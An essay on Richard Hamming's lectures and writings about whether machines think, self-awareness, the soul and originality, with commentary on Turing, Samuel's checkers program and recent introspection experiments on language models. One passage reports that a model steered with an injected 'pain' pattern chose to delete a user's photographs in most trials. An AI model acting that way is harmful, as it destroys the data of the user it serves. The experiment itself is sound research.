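# Richard Hamming on consciousness, the self and whether humans are machines

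## What did Hamming ask about thinking machines, and where are his views recorded?

Richard Wesley Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who spent most of his working life with computers. In 1945 he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, where he programmed the calculating machines that solved the physicists' equations. The next year he moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he stayed for thirty years and invented error-correcting codes, which add check digits to a message so that a machine can find and correct a wrong digit by itself. He received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1968 for those codes and for his work on numerical methods and automatic coding systems, according to the citation on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming Resources* page. He taught at that school, in Monterey, California, from 1976 and gave his last lecture in December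 1997, a few weeks before he died.

One of the topics he taught there was whether machines can think. He also discussed self-awareness, the soul and free will, since explaining what a machine lacks requires some account of human beings.

The Naval Postgraduate School's *MV4000 Hamming* catalogue entry lists the course as EC4000, "Learning to Learn", a capstone for graduate students. Students called it "Hamming on Hamming" because he drew so much of it from his own career. Almost all of them were military officers, about 15% from foreign forces. In the book of the course, *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997, reissued by Stripe Press in 2020), Hamming explained that the course had no real technical content and that he wanted to teach a style of thinking that would still serve his students around 2020. He included AI for a practical reason, warning that officers who believed computers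 cannot think would be slow to use them, and that those who took it for granted that computers can think were heading for "a first class failure".

Hamming had little patience for philosophy. The mathematician Philip Davis, who knew him slightly, described him in *Richard Hamming* (1998) as a "technological realist" who saw little point in asking why, in the philosophical sense, a piece of mathematics works if it does work. In the AI chapters, Hamming likewise remarks that science has so far done more than philosophy to improve life, and when a claim is disputed, he usually asks what experiment would settle it.

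### The book, the recordings and the slides

The book is the most reliable record of what Hamming thought. Chapters 6 to 8 are titled "Limits of Computer Applications". He had ended his chapters on hardware and software with remarks on their limits, and he wanted to do the same for applications. Chapter 6 covers the problem of definition, the religious background and the early game-playing programs. Chapter 7 discusses programs that prove theorems, compose music and help with diagnosis, and then turns to originality and free will. Chapter 8 is two pages long and consists mostly of nine observations for the reader to argue over and some replies to things students usually said. A line in it is often a reminder of an argument Hamming made at more length in chapter 6 or 7. He deliberately kept the digressions and repetitions of a lecture.

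The Naval Postgraduate School videotaped the whole course in the spring of 1995, and the index of its *Hamming on Hamming* collection dates the three AI sessions to 7, 11 and 13 April. At the start of the first, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) - I* (1995), Hamming told the class that he had spent much of the previous night thinking about the topic and that his material would be "somewhat different than it is in the book, but not too different". Much of the book's text must have existed by then, since an aside in chapter 7 is dated 1994. The web page for that session gives his spoken opening followed without a break by the first paragraph of chapter 6, so only the first few sentences are evidence of anything beyond the book. The pages for *Artificial Intelligence (AI) - II* (1995) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) - III* (1995) contain only sentences that match the openings of chapters 7 and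 8.

The book is no substitute for a record of the 13 April session, because students did much of the talking that day. The Naval Postgraduate School keeps transcripts of nearly every lecture, including this one, in an online repository, but the page for this session, *Hamming08 Transcript*, shows the file's name and history but not its text. The transcript is also raw. According to the school's project note, *Create transcripts of Hamming course videos*, some words on the tapes are hard to make out, and transcribers have marked the doubtful phrases.

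Apart from the video, the source for what happened on 13 April is a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence III* (2003), which paraphrases 23 contributions from students and a handful of Hamming's replies. All three sessions have such slides. They are useful, but Hamming did not write them, although his name is on the title page. They are dated 20 April 2003, more than five years after his death.

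The slides clearly include material that other people added later. Those for the second session, *Artificial Intelligence II* (2003), mention the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by an IBM computer in May 1997 and recommend a book from 2002. Those for the third include the Semantic Web, a scheme for making web pages readable by programs, in a student's contribution, with a web address that contains the year 2001. The slides for the opening session, *Artificial Intelligence I* (2003), have the most added material. They cover the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (a person who follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols, and so answers questions in a language he does not understand), the physicist Roger Penrose's four positions on awareness and computation, and whether bats have experiences that humans cannot conceive. None of this is in Hamming's three chapters. The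 same slides introduce the Turing test with the remark "Hamming doesn't discuss this", though he does discuss it in chapter 6. Perhaps the remark is true only of the taped lecture.

One slide compares AI to the photon, which is both particle and wave, and suggests that a machine might be both intelligent and not intelligent. This comparison does not appear in the chapters. Hamming may have made it in class, or whoever wrote the slides may have added it. Ideas that appear only on the slides are weak evidence of his views.

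Hamming also wrote an earlier typescript, *My Current Opinions on Artificial Intelligence*, dated June 1986. The school's archive lists it among his papers and speeches, but the catalogue record has no abstract or text, so we can't tell from it how much his opinions changed between 1986 and the book.

### Two undefined words

Hamming thought "Can machines think?" was a badly put question. He offered a narrower one: can people write programs that will produce thinking from a von Neumann machine, meaning an ordinary computer that steps through instructions held in its memory? He narrowed the question because some people argued that neural networks, when built as physical devices and not simulated on a digital computer, might do what no digital computer can. "But then again they might not", he added. He preferred to ask which of life's burdens machines could relieve.

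Each version needs its terms defined, and Hamming had seen people fail to define them since the late 1940s. In a discussion at Bell Labs, someone proposed that a machine could not have organic parts. Hamming replied that this ruled out wooden parts, and the proposer withdrew the definition. Then, "to be nasty", Hamming suggested a harder case. Suppose engineers learned to remove a large part of a frog's nervous system, keep it alive and use it as a computer's storage. He asked whether it would be a machine, and how one would feel about calling it a machine if it worked as content-addressable storage, which finds an item by its contents rather than its location.

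The frog example is a problem for any definition of a machine based on material, because the operation changes the tissue's function but not the tissue itself. If the wired-up tissue is a machine, then a machine can be alive and made of nerve cells. If it is not, then a computer could contain a part that does exactly what a memory chip does but is not a machine. Hamming did not say which answer he preferred. The example does not show that a whole frog is a machine, still less a whole person, but it removes the easiest reason for saying that they are not.

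"Thinking" was also hard to define. A Jesuit-trained engineer told the same group that thinking is what humans can do and machines cannot. Hamming and his colleagues answered that people could work to reduce any current difference between the two with better machines and programs, and that it was not clear any difference would remain in the end. Under the engineer's definition, anything a machine learned to do would no longer count as thinking. Hamming observed that most people want a definition that includes them and excludes stones and trees, but they disagree about the higher animals. Some say that thinking is what Newton and Einstein did, then realize that this excludes nearly everyone, including themselves. Without definitions, he wrote, "there can be no real proof one way or the other".

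### The two ends of the scale

Hamming described two extreme positions. The first, which he called hard AI, follows strict physics in regarding a person as only a collection of molecules in a field of radiant energy. On this view, there is no essential difference between a human and a machine, and a suitably programmed machine can do whatever a human can. If no program has yet managed to think, that is because the programmers have not understood what they were doing. (In chapter 7 he restricts the claim to what humans can do "in the intellectual area".) At the other extreme are people who believe that God or the gods gave humans some special property, such as a soul, even if evolution did the rest. Hamming compared them to the vitalists of early chemistry, who held that only living things could make organic compounds. He placed near this extreme those who, like himself, felt sure of their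 own self-awareness but could offer no satisfactory test for it.

Hard AI combines a claim about what humans are with a claim about what programs can do, and the first does not by itself imply the second. Even if a person is nothing more than molecules, a digital computer might not be able to do everything those molecules do. Hamming's hedge about neural networks allows for this possibility. Hard AI therefore depends on the further premise that ordinary computation is enough, which Hamming did not make explicit when he reported the position.

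Hamming's hard AI is not quite what philosophers call strong AI, although the *Artificial Intelligence I* slides use Searle's term where the chapter uses Hamming's. The slides define strong AI as the view that an appropriately programmed computer "is a mind". The hard AI people Hamming describes in chapter 7 judge success only by what a machine does. His scale has no obvious place for someone who holds one of the four positions the slides take from Penrose, that a program might match every human performance but would not be aware of anything.

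### The Turing test and the smallest program that could think

The best-known way around the missing definitions is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Hamming's version, a human is at the end of one teletype line and a programmed machine is at the end of another, and if the average person cannot tell which is which, that proves the machine thinks. Hamming thought Turing had "in a sense evaded" the question. That is fair, but Turing did so openly. An introduction to his radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) points out that he had called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he meant the test to replace it.

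Hamming objected that science normally starts with easier problems and goes on to harder ones, while the Turing test starts with an adult human in open conversation, which is about as hard a case as anyone could choose. This is sensible advice on research, and it fits his defence of games as a testing ground, where the rules and the measure of success are clear. It is weaker as an objection to the test, because a test that is too hard to start with may still be a good final goal, and the complaint does not establish that a machine which passed would not be thinking. Starting small also means giving up the criterion Turing supplied. Judging whether a small program thinks requires another one, and Hamming had only his own readiness to believe that it did.

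Hamming asked himself roughly how small a program could be and still be one he believed could think. If the smallest such program were cut in two, neither piece could think, since otherwise that piece would be a smaller thinking program. He thought about this every night as he put his head on the pillow. After a year he had got nowhere, and he decided that it was the wrong question. Perhaps, he thought, thinking is not "a yes-no thing" but a matter of degree.

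If thinking is a yes-or-no property and at least one program has it, there must be a shortest thinking program (or several of the same length), whether or not anybody ever finds it. This is because the length of a program is a whole number of symbols, and any non-empty collection of such numbers has a least member. So if there were no shortest thinking program, either no program thinks or thinking is not a yes-or-no property, which is close to Hamming's conclusion. But failing for a year to imagine such a program does not prove that it does not exist. A standard example from computer science shows that a program can exist even when there is no general way to find it. Every string of digits has a shortest program that prints it, but there is provably no general method for finding that program.

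His failure has other explanations that fit at least as well. The smallest thinking program might run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to picture. Perhaps no program thinks, as people at the vitalist end would expect. Or he may have been unable to recognise a thinking program because he had no definition of thinking, which would match his own diagnosis of the whole subject. The question itself may even have been flawed, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in and on how much is built into the machine, so "smallest" has no single meaning.

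The idea of degrees does not get rid of the smallest program either. If some programs do not think at all and others think a little, then by the same argument there is a shortest program that thinks a little. The question of which program that is goes away only if even the most trivial program thinks a little, or if the border between none and a little is itself blurred. Hamming did not say that he accepted either possibility.

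Thinking may still be a matter of degree, and the chapter has better support for this idea than the sleepless year. People agree that stones don't think and that Newton did, but they disagree about the higher animals, as one would expect if thinking comes in degrees. Hamming was tentative about the idea. He wrote "perhaps" and "maybe" in chapter 6, and in chapter 8 he lists it among the observations to argue over, a few lines after telling readers to imagine the shortest program that could think, an exercise he had given up on himself.

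Others drew a firmer conclusion from the idea that thinking comes in degrees. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes Herbert Simon, one of the AI pioneers whose work Hamming describes, as writing in 1995 that computers had been thinking "in smaller or bigger ways" for 35 years. According to the slides, a student in the debate of 13 April 1995 called thinking "a continuum of abilities" and inferred that a machine can do it. On this view, a checkers program might think a little. Hamming used the idea to change the question to "To what extent can machines think?", which he left his students to answer. He does not suggest in any of the three chapters that self-awareness might also come in degrees.

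## Did Hamming think that self-awareness, feeling or a soul could be shown to exist?

Hamming believed that he was self-aware but did not think that he or anyone else could prove it. He never wrote that he had a soul. In chapter 6 he moves from chemistry to religion, physics and introspection without finding a proof, and concludes that the discussion has reached "a stalemate". He wrote that people can assert whatever they please, but it "proves nothing at all to most people". The three chapters hardly mention emotions such as gladness or love. His students raised them in the debate of 13 April 1995.

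### Vitalism in chemistry

Hamming's account of how chemists gave up vitalism begins "around 1823", when the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler synthesized urea, a waste product of the human body. Hamming thought that most chemists were still vitalists in 1850, but that most now believe they could in principle make any compound the body makes. He pointed out that nobody has proved this or ever could. Chemists changed their minds because they kept making more compounds and saw no reason they would have to stop.

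The synthesis of urea is usually dated to 1828. Hamming's date is close to when the substance was first made, but it is wrong for the discovery. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, recounts that Wöhler published a reaction in 1824 that yielded oxalic acid and white crystals he could not identify, and that he identified the crystals as urea four years later. Ramberg also reports that historians now agree the synthesis had little effect on vitalism. Wöhler's teacher, Jakob Berzelius, still described a vital force in his 1837 textbook, in a long introduction to organic chemistry that never mentions urea. Hamming called urea only the beginning, so he avoided the popular story that one experiment ended vitalism. His remark about 1850 is also plausible, since Hermann Kolbe wrote in an 1854 textbook that belief in a life force had been common until recently.

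Some early reactions to urea resemble later arguments about machines. The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted that Wöhler had made urea but doubted that it was truly organic. Similarly, under the Jesuit-trained engineer's definition, anything a machine learned to do would no longer count as thinking. Wöhler remarked to Berzelius that his ingredients had come from organic matter, so a believer in vital forces could say something organic had survived in them. One of the students on 13 April raised a similar objection about programs, that a thinking person has to write them.

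The comparison fails for self-awareness, however, because Hamming admitted that he had no satisfactory test for it. A chemist can test whether a white powder is urea, and the test gives the same result whether the powder came from a kidney or a flask. Wöhler needed such a test to show that he had made urea. The history of chemistry may therefore be a reason to expect machines to do more and more of what people do, but it does not provide a way to recognise awareness in a machine.

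### The soul on the scale

Hamming told a story about people in the late Middle Ages who wanted to know when the soul left the body. They put a dying man on a scale and watched for a sudden change in weight, but saw only a slow loss as the body decayed. Hamming concluded that the soul they were sure the man had apparently "did not have material weight".

He gave no source for this. The thirteenth-century friar Salimbene tells a related story in the part of his chronicle titled *On Frederick II*, though it mentions no scale. The emperor shut a living man in a cask until he died, hoping to show that the soul perished too. The well-documented weighings are much later and had the opposite result. Duncan MacDougall, a physician in Haverhill, Massachusetts, weighed dying patients in their beds on a platform scale. His first patient lost about an ounce an hour through breath and sweat, and then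 three-quarters of an ounce within a few seconds at the moment of death. In *Hypothesis Concerning Soul Substance*, MacDougall (1907) suggested that the weight lost at death was the soul.

MacDougall's evidence was poor. He threw out two of his six cases. In another he could not tell within eighteen minutes when the man had died, and a fourth patient lost a further ounce some minutes after death. Fifteen dogs lost no weight, but he had drugged them to keep them still, which he admitted spoiled the comparison. Another physician, Augustus Clarke, soon objected that a body warms and sweats when the lungs stop cooling the blood, and that dogs do not sweat this way. MacDougall himself wrote that many more experiments were needed.

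Hamming may have misremembered MacDougall's experiment, changing the century and the result, or he may have picked up a legend. His point holds either way, because no reading of the scale would have settled the question. MacDougall conceded that the soul might have no weight, so finding no weight loss would not be an argument against survival after death. Even if something with weight did leave the body, that would not show that it had ever thought or felt anything. Hamming appropriately concluded only that the soul had no weight.

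### A machine that prints "I have a soul"

Strict physics includes only molecules and radiant energy, so it doesn't support belief in a soul. Yet Hamming wrote that "some of us, when considering our own feelings", believe that we are self-aware. He said he could easily get a machine to print "I have a soul" or "I am self-aware", but that this would not impress his readers. He thought they would be more inclined to believe a person who said the same thing, because each of us feels by introspection that we have these properties, and long experience has taught us that other people are similar to us.

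Philosophers call this the argument from analogy for other minds. I know that I am aware and that my awareness leads me to say so. Other people resemble me in body and behaviour, so when they say that they are aware, it is probably for the same reason. The machine does not resemble me, and we already know that it printed the sentence because somebody instructed it to.

Probability theory makes the difference more exact. By Bayes' rule, hearing a sentence multiplies the odds that the speaker is aware by

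$$\frac{P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{aware})}{P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{not aware})}$$

A program whose only instruction is to print "I am self-aware" will print it whether or not it is self-aware. Both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the output doesn't change the odds that the program is self-aware. A person's statement that they are self-aware is evidence only if an unaware person would be less likely to make it. Nobody can measure that, because nobody can question a group of people known to be unaware, so people have to rely on analogy with themselves.

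Each of us has observed awareness from the inside in only one person, and a single case is a weak basis for a conclusion about everyone. Shared ancestry and similar brains strengthen the inference about other people, but it still requires knowing which similarities matter. An ordinary computer might be aware if awareness depends on how the parts work together, but not if it depends on living nerve cells. Hamming noticed that people also draw the line to suit themselves. He remarked that racism still asserts differences between humans, "me being always the better person!"

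Introspection is not always reliable either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review of experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. This is evidence against people's explanations of what they do, but much weaker evidence against the bare claim to be aware of something. Hamming shouldn't have treated "I have a soul" the same way as "I am self-aware". It is hard to see how introspection could reveal something that outlives the body, and most people who say they have a soul learned to say so from others, which makes their statement more like the machine's printout than Hamming's contrast implies.

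Turing (1950) had already answered a more demanding version of this argument. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He called merely signalling an emotion "an easy contrivance". Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man, which would leave everyone believing only in their own mind. Turing noted that people avoid this in practice by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

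Turing then imagined an oral examination. The examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why it has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the writer answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubted that Jefferson would call it an easy contrivance. He thought Jefferson meant by that phrase something like switching on a recording. Hamming's printing machine is an easy contrivance in this sense, so Turing could have agreed that it proves nothing.

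Turing's reply works against anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It is weaker against Hamming's analogy, which requires only probability and gives a reason for treating people and machines differently. Turing also accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he thought nobody had to solve it before deciding whether machines can think. His reply therefore doesn't supply the test for self-awareness that Hamming lacked.

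### By what force could awareness move molecules?

A person who says "I am self-aware" moves lips and air, and those consist of molecules. In chapter 7, Hamming asks by what forces self-awareness affects the paths of the molecules. If there are forces unknown to physics, he wants to know how they push on matter. If they cannot push on matter, how can they affect the real world at all? He called it "a hard choice to have to make", and he left it to the reader. (He uses the same picture of colliding molecules when he discusses free will.)

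A materialist answers that awareness is itself some physical activity of the brain. No extra force is needed, because the nerve cells whose activity is the awareness already act on their neighbours in the ordinary way. The materialist must still explain why that activity feels like anything. One of Penrose's positions on the slides for Hamming's session of 7 April combines materialism with a rejection of hard AI. On this view, physical action in the brain produces awareness, but no computation could even simulate it.

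On the dualist view, awareness is non-physical but moves matter, so some molecules in the brain must depart from the paths that physics predicts. Such departures could in principle be detected, but nobody has found any. Hamming left a little room for dualism by mentioning dark matter, about which, he said, physics knew nothing except its gravitational attraction. But astronomers inferred dark matter from the way visible matter moves. If an unknown force acted on the brain, careful measurement should reveal it in the same way, and dualists have no such evidence.

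The epiphenomenalist accepts the second half of Hamming's dilemma. On this view, the brain produces awareness, but awareness has no effect on anything, including how molecules move. This requires no change to physics, but it implies that awareness is not what makes Hamming say he is self-aware. He would say the same words without it, so his testimony would be no better evidence than the machine's printout. Anyone who trusts their own report of being aware therefore has a reason to reject epiphenomenalism.

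Hamming did not name these positions. The slides define materialism and dualism, and describe consciousness on the materialist view as "just a byproduct of fancy chemistry and physics". That wording fits epiphenomenalism at least as well as materialism, since a byproduct need not have any effects.

### Is awareness like friction?

Hamming gave a possible answer to the dilemma in the same chapter, although he did not connect the two. He wrote that large organizations of parts can produce new effects. For example, there is no friction between molecules, but most large structures show it. He suggested that thinking might arise in the same way from parts that do not think, and be "just an artifact of largeness". He said that one could not flatly deny this, because we do not know what thinking is.

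The analogy would answer the question about forces. When a book slides across a table and stops, the two surfaces touch at small rough spots, where the atoms catch and deform each other. This turns the energy of the sliding into random vibration, which is heat. "Friction" is a name for the combined effect of many ordinary forces between atoms, not a new force. If self-awareness were like this, it could have effects without adding anything to physics.

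But friction is a good example because physicists can explain it from the parts. Someone who knew how all the atoms moved would know that the book slows down and warms up, and would have nothing left to explain about friction. So far, nobody has explained felt experience this way. A complete account of which nerve cells fire when a person burns a finger would explain why the hand pulls back and the person cries out, but it would not obviously explain why the burn hurts. Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness.

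A materialist can reply that this is only present ignorance, and that a chemist in 1820 could have said the same about living things. That is a fair warning against declaring the problem insoluble. But the cases are not quite parallel, because vitalists thought chemistry could not explain something bodies do, such as making urea, while the hard problem is what remains after somebody has explained everything the body does. Hamming's friction analogy works better for thinking, if thinking is a kind of performance, and he applied it only to thinking. Size alone is also not enough. A heap of sand can have any number of grains without thinking, and Hamming warned that the obstacle seemed to be writing the program more than building a bigger machine.

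### What the students said about feeling

One student on 13 April said that machines can think but argued that they cannot feel, and asked whether a chess program takes any pleasure in winning. Jefferson made a similar argument in 1949, when he included pleasure at success among the things no mechanism could feel. The slides record no reply from Hamming.

Another student said that nobody can program feelings into a machine and that only humans can love and hate. This time Hamming responded. He mentioned a story about a robot that had killed a person, and asked whether a computer with the same sensory experience as humans might do better than they do. He added that machines can make other machines. At least in the slides' paraphrase, his reply is about performance rather than feeling. A computer with cameras and microphones as good as human eyes and ears would have more information, but it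 might still not feel glad about anything. Perhaps Hamming meant "sensory experience" to include what it is like to see or to be in pain. In that case he was assuming that the machine could already feel, which was the point in dispute.

A third student defined thinking as the ability to ask questions, said that questions come from needs, and asked what a computer needs. The student knew that he or she had limits but doubted that a computer could realize that it had any, because in the student's view it has no self-awareness. Turing had also responded to a similar objection, arguing that a machine can be its own subject matter, for example when it helps to write its own programs or predicts the effect of changes to its own structure. A computer that displays a warning when its memory is nearly full has information about one of its limits, but it may or may not be aware of that limit. The student's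 example does not distinguish having the information from being aware of the limit.

Late in the debate a student came up with something very like Hamming's printed sentence. The student said that a programmer could have a computer ask "Can a computer think?", but that the program would be asking, not the computer. Hamming joked that a teacher sometimes feels that a class is only simulating intelligence. The joke illustrates Turing's point about other minds, because a teacher judging students, like someone judging a computer, has only their performance to go on.

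### Do language models' reports track their internal states?

Today's language models learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, and they produce sentences like Hamming's without anyone typing them in. These sentences are still no better as evidence, because the training text is full of people describing their inner lives, and a model could learn to write such descriptions whether or not they were true of it. But researchers can now change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes, which Hamming did not consider.

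Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several models made by Anthropic. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for a control text to get a pattern for "all caps". He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer to it. Even with the best placement and strength of the injection, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Lindsey also warned that the models' further descriptions of the experience may be embellishment.

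Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, ran a similar test on three smaller models that anyone can download. He used a pattern that earlier researchers had linked to pain because it separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. As a control, he showed each model its own altered answers without the pattern, to measure how much it could guess from the words alone. The largest model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. However, a simple statistical classifier reading the activations could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The pain pattern also affected the largest model's choices. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern, compared with 16% to 29% under sadness.

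"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pattern produced words like "guilty" and "ashamed" but none for physical pain, so a model that declined to call it pain might have been right. But that cannot explain why the largest model, in its standard form, answered every time that nothing had changed. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested, so Ferrara's finding may not hold for larger models.

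These experiments supply part of the test that Hamming lacked. If a model reports a thought about shouting more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent, the ratio in Bayes' rule is above 1, and the report is evidence about the model's state. Nobody can yet test the report "I am self-aware" this way, because nobody knows which pattern of activations, if any, would be self-awareness. Lindsey said that his claims did not cover subjective experience. Ferrara also trained a small add-on to the two smaller models that made them name the injected state correctly on every new task, but that accuracy is no reason to think that the add-on made them feel anything.

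## How much of human thought did he think was mechanical?

Hamming believed his students had no good reason to be sure that human thought isn't mechanical, though he never said that it is. He took abilities that people regard as signs of a mind, such as learning and originality, and argued that programs already had them or that people might exercise them much as a program does. At the end of chapter 7 he raised a doubt about this approach because it considers only results.

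### Samuel's checkers program

His main example of learning was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. The program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score. In simplified form, the score was

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each $x$ measures one feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and each weight $w$ sets how much that feature counts. The program chose the move with the best score, assuming the opponent would reply well, so it needed better weights to play better.

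In Hamming's account, Samuel copied the program and slightly changed one or more weights in the copy. The two versions played perhaps ten games against each other, and the winner was probably the better program. The machine kept changing the same weights until no small change helped, then moved on to others, and cycled through the weights many times. It ended up playing much better than Samuel did.

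Samuel's actual procedure, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), learned from individual moves as well as from whole games. It used two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. Alpha compared the score it had given its previous position with a new score calculated by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so Alpha shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favour. When Alpha won a game, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha had lost three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case it was stuck at a point where every small change made it worse. Samuel found that after 8 to 10 hours of play the program was better than he was.

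Hamming expected readers to object that the machine had not really learned, because a program had told it how to learn. He replied that a geometry course does the same thing to students, who can't solve the problems until the teacher puts "a program" into them. He added that people are born with "a somewhat larger initial program" than a new computer has. He asked readers if they were sure that chance events had not simply programmed them.

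This is a good reply to the objection as he stated it. If being told how to learn rules out learning, then schoolchildren don't learn either. But Samuel gave his program more than a method for learning. He also gave it a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time, and wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way for it to invent its own. He set its goal too. If he had reversed the sign of the term for having more pieces than the opponent, the program would have got better at giving its pieces away. Geometry students also get their concepts and goals from a teacher, but they can decide that geometry is boring, and a few later invent concepts of their own.

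Samuel (1983), in *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, contrasted children with computers. Children, he said, learn to talk whether or not their parents try to teach them, because they are born with the desire and the ability to learn. Computers have no such desire and learn only if somebody tells them to and tells them how. "Putting in a program" is a poor description of how a child learns to talk, since no parent puts in the rules of grammar, though Hamming could have counted the child's instinct as part of the larger initial program.

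It doesn't fit Hamming's own view of teaching very well either. In *Hamming, Learning to Learn*, a class on computer-aided instruction given a month after the AI debate, Hamming (1995) retold the old story that there is no royal road to geometry. He added that money and coaching help a runner only a little. The learner has to practise. Samuel's program also had to practise, so in this respect it was more like a pupil than Hamming's phrase suggests.

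### How strong was its opponent?

Hamming wrote that the program had beaten a Connecticut state champion, and he asked whether its surprising moves in that game showed originality. The opponent was Robert Nealey, who played it in 1962. IBM's research newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, but IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now describes him only as a "self-described" master. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook. He says Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and that no recognised master had ever won the title.

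The game wasn't very good. By Chinook's analysis it was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave Samuel's program a free king. Nine moves later the program blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Samuel's notes on the game call this blunder "le coup de maître", the master stroke. Nealey won a rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that even an improved version could not outplay masters.

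This weakens Hamming's argument about originality but not his argument about learning, which needs only a program that improves with experience. Nealey said that nearly all the play before his losing move had already appeared in print, so the new part of the game was mostly an ending that both sides played badly.

### The triangle proof

Hamming's better example of originality was a program that proved theorems in school geometry. One of these was that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles at the base are also equal. Most people prove this by drawing a line from the top of the triangle to the base and showing that the two halves match. The program drew no line. It took a triangle ABC, with B at the top and BA equal to BC, and compared it with CBA, the same triangle flipped over. BA equals BC, BC equals BA, and the angle at B equals itself. Triangles are congruent if two sides and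 the angle between them match, so the angle at A equals the angle at C.

Hamming called the proof "elegant, correct, and surprising", and said that the programmers had not known it, although it was in a footnote in his copy of Euclid. He traced it to their instructions, which told the program to try the figure as it stood first and to draw extra lines only when stuck. Without extra lines there is only one triangle, so the program can only compare it with itself. Hamming admitted that, in a sense, the proof "was programmed in". He added that more of his readers would have found it if their teachers had given them the same instructions, and asked what test would separate the readers' originality from the program's.

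The proof goes back to Pappus of Alexandria in the fourth century. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rediscovered it in 1956 by working out on paper what a geometry program might do. Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM had a working geometry program a few years later, and many retellings, probably including Hamming's, credit that program with the proof.

If so, the example is weaker evidence about machines, since a person imitating a program may notice something promising that no rule pointed to. But it is quite good evidence for Hamming's suspicion about people, because Minsky was trying to follow simple rules and they led him to an elegant proof he had not expected.

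### Can people produce anything logically new?

Hamming distinguished two kinds of novelty. A result has logical novelty if it was not implied by what its producer started with. It has psychological novelty if it was implied but still surprises whoever sees it. He thought working machines never produce logical novelty but produce plenty of psychological novelty, because programmers are constantly surprised by what their own programs do.

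He then asked whether people can do any better. He said reports of great discoveries often show that past experience led the discoverer to the result. He also said that mathematicians' postulates, definitions and logic already imply every theorem, so the theorems are only psychologically novel, though he warned readers not to think this makes them trivial. According to the slides for the 13 April session, Hamming told the class that the creator of something like relativity, when examined closely, turns out to have reached it little by little. Einstein, for example, had asked himself as a child about travelling at the speed of light.

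Hamming was right about theorems, but his argument about discoveries treats experiences that lead someone to an idea as if they implied it. In 1905 Einstein assumed that light in empty space has the same speed for every observer in steady motion. He could not have deduced this from Newton's mechanics, which implies that an observer chasing a beam of light would measure a lower speed. Deduction can show that two theories conflict, but not which one to change. Einstein's childhood question may explain why he thought of the answer, but it doesn't imply it.

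Hamming's own work is another counterexample. For his error-correcting codes, he needed a way to measure the distance between two strings of binary digits. He rejected the ordinary straight-line distance and counted the places where the strings differ. Many theorems follow from that definition, but nothing in earlier mathematics implied that he should adopt it. In chapter 25, on creativity, he says only that apparently nobody had done it before and that it advanced the field.

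Hamming could reply that a person starts with more than premises. If the laws of physics fix everything that happens, the state of Einstein's brain and surroundings when he was a child already implied relativity. But that state would also have implied every mistake he made. In that sense nobody could produce logical novelty, and the term would be useless for comparing people with machines. If only beliefs and premises count, both people and machines can produce logical novelty. The rules of checkers and the record of a few games don't imply that a feature will stay useful, yet Samuel's program increased the weights of features on that kind of evidence. So Hamming could still say that people and machines are alike here, but he would need a different reason.

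Turing had made a similar point about surprise in 1951, in reply to Ada Lovelace. She had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order, unless it is faulty, but said we need not know what our orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would say the machine had originated it. He also thought programming a machine to think would be much like teaching.

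Turing was therefore willing to count a result as original if it surprised someone. But surprise depends on the observer. A proof that astonishes one programmer might be obvious to another, even though the program does exactly the same thing. Hamming saw that being new isn't enough either. When a friend wanted to do something original with a computer, Hamming told him to multiply two random ten-digit numbers, since almost certainly nobody had done so before. The friend was not pleased. Hamming concluded that we want creative work to have value, and he suggested that it usefully connects things nobody had seen as related.

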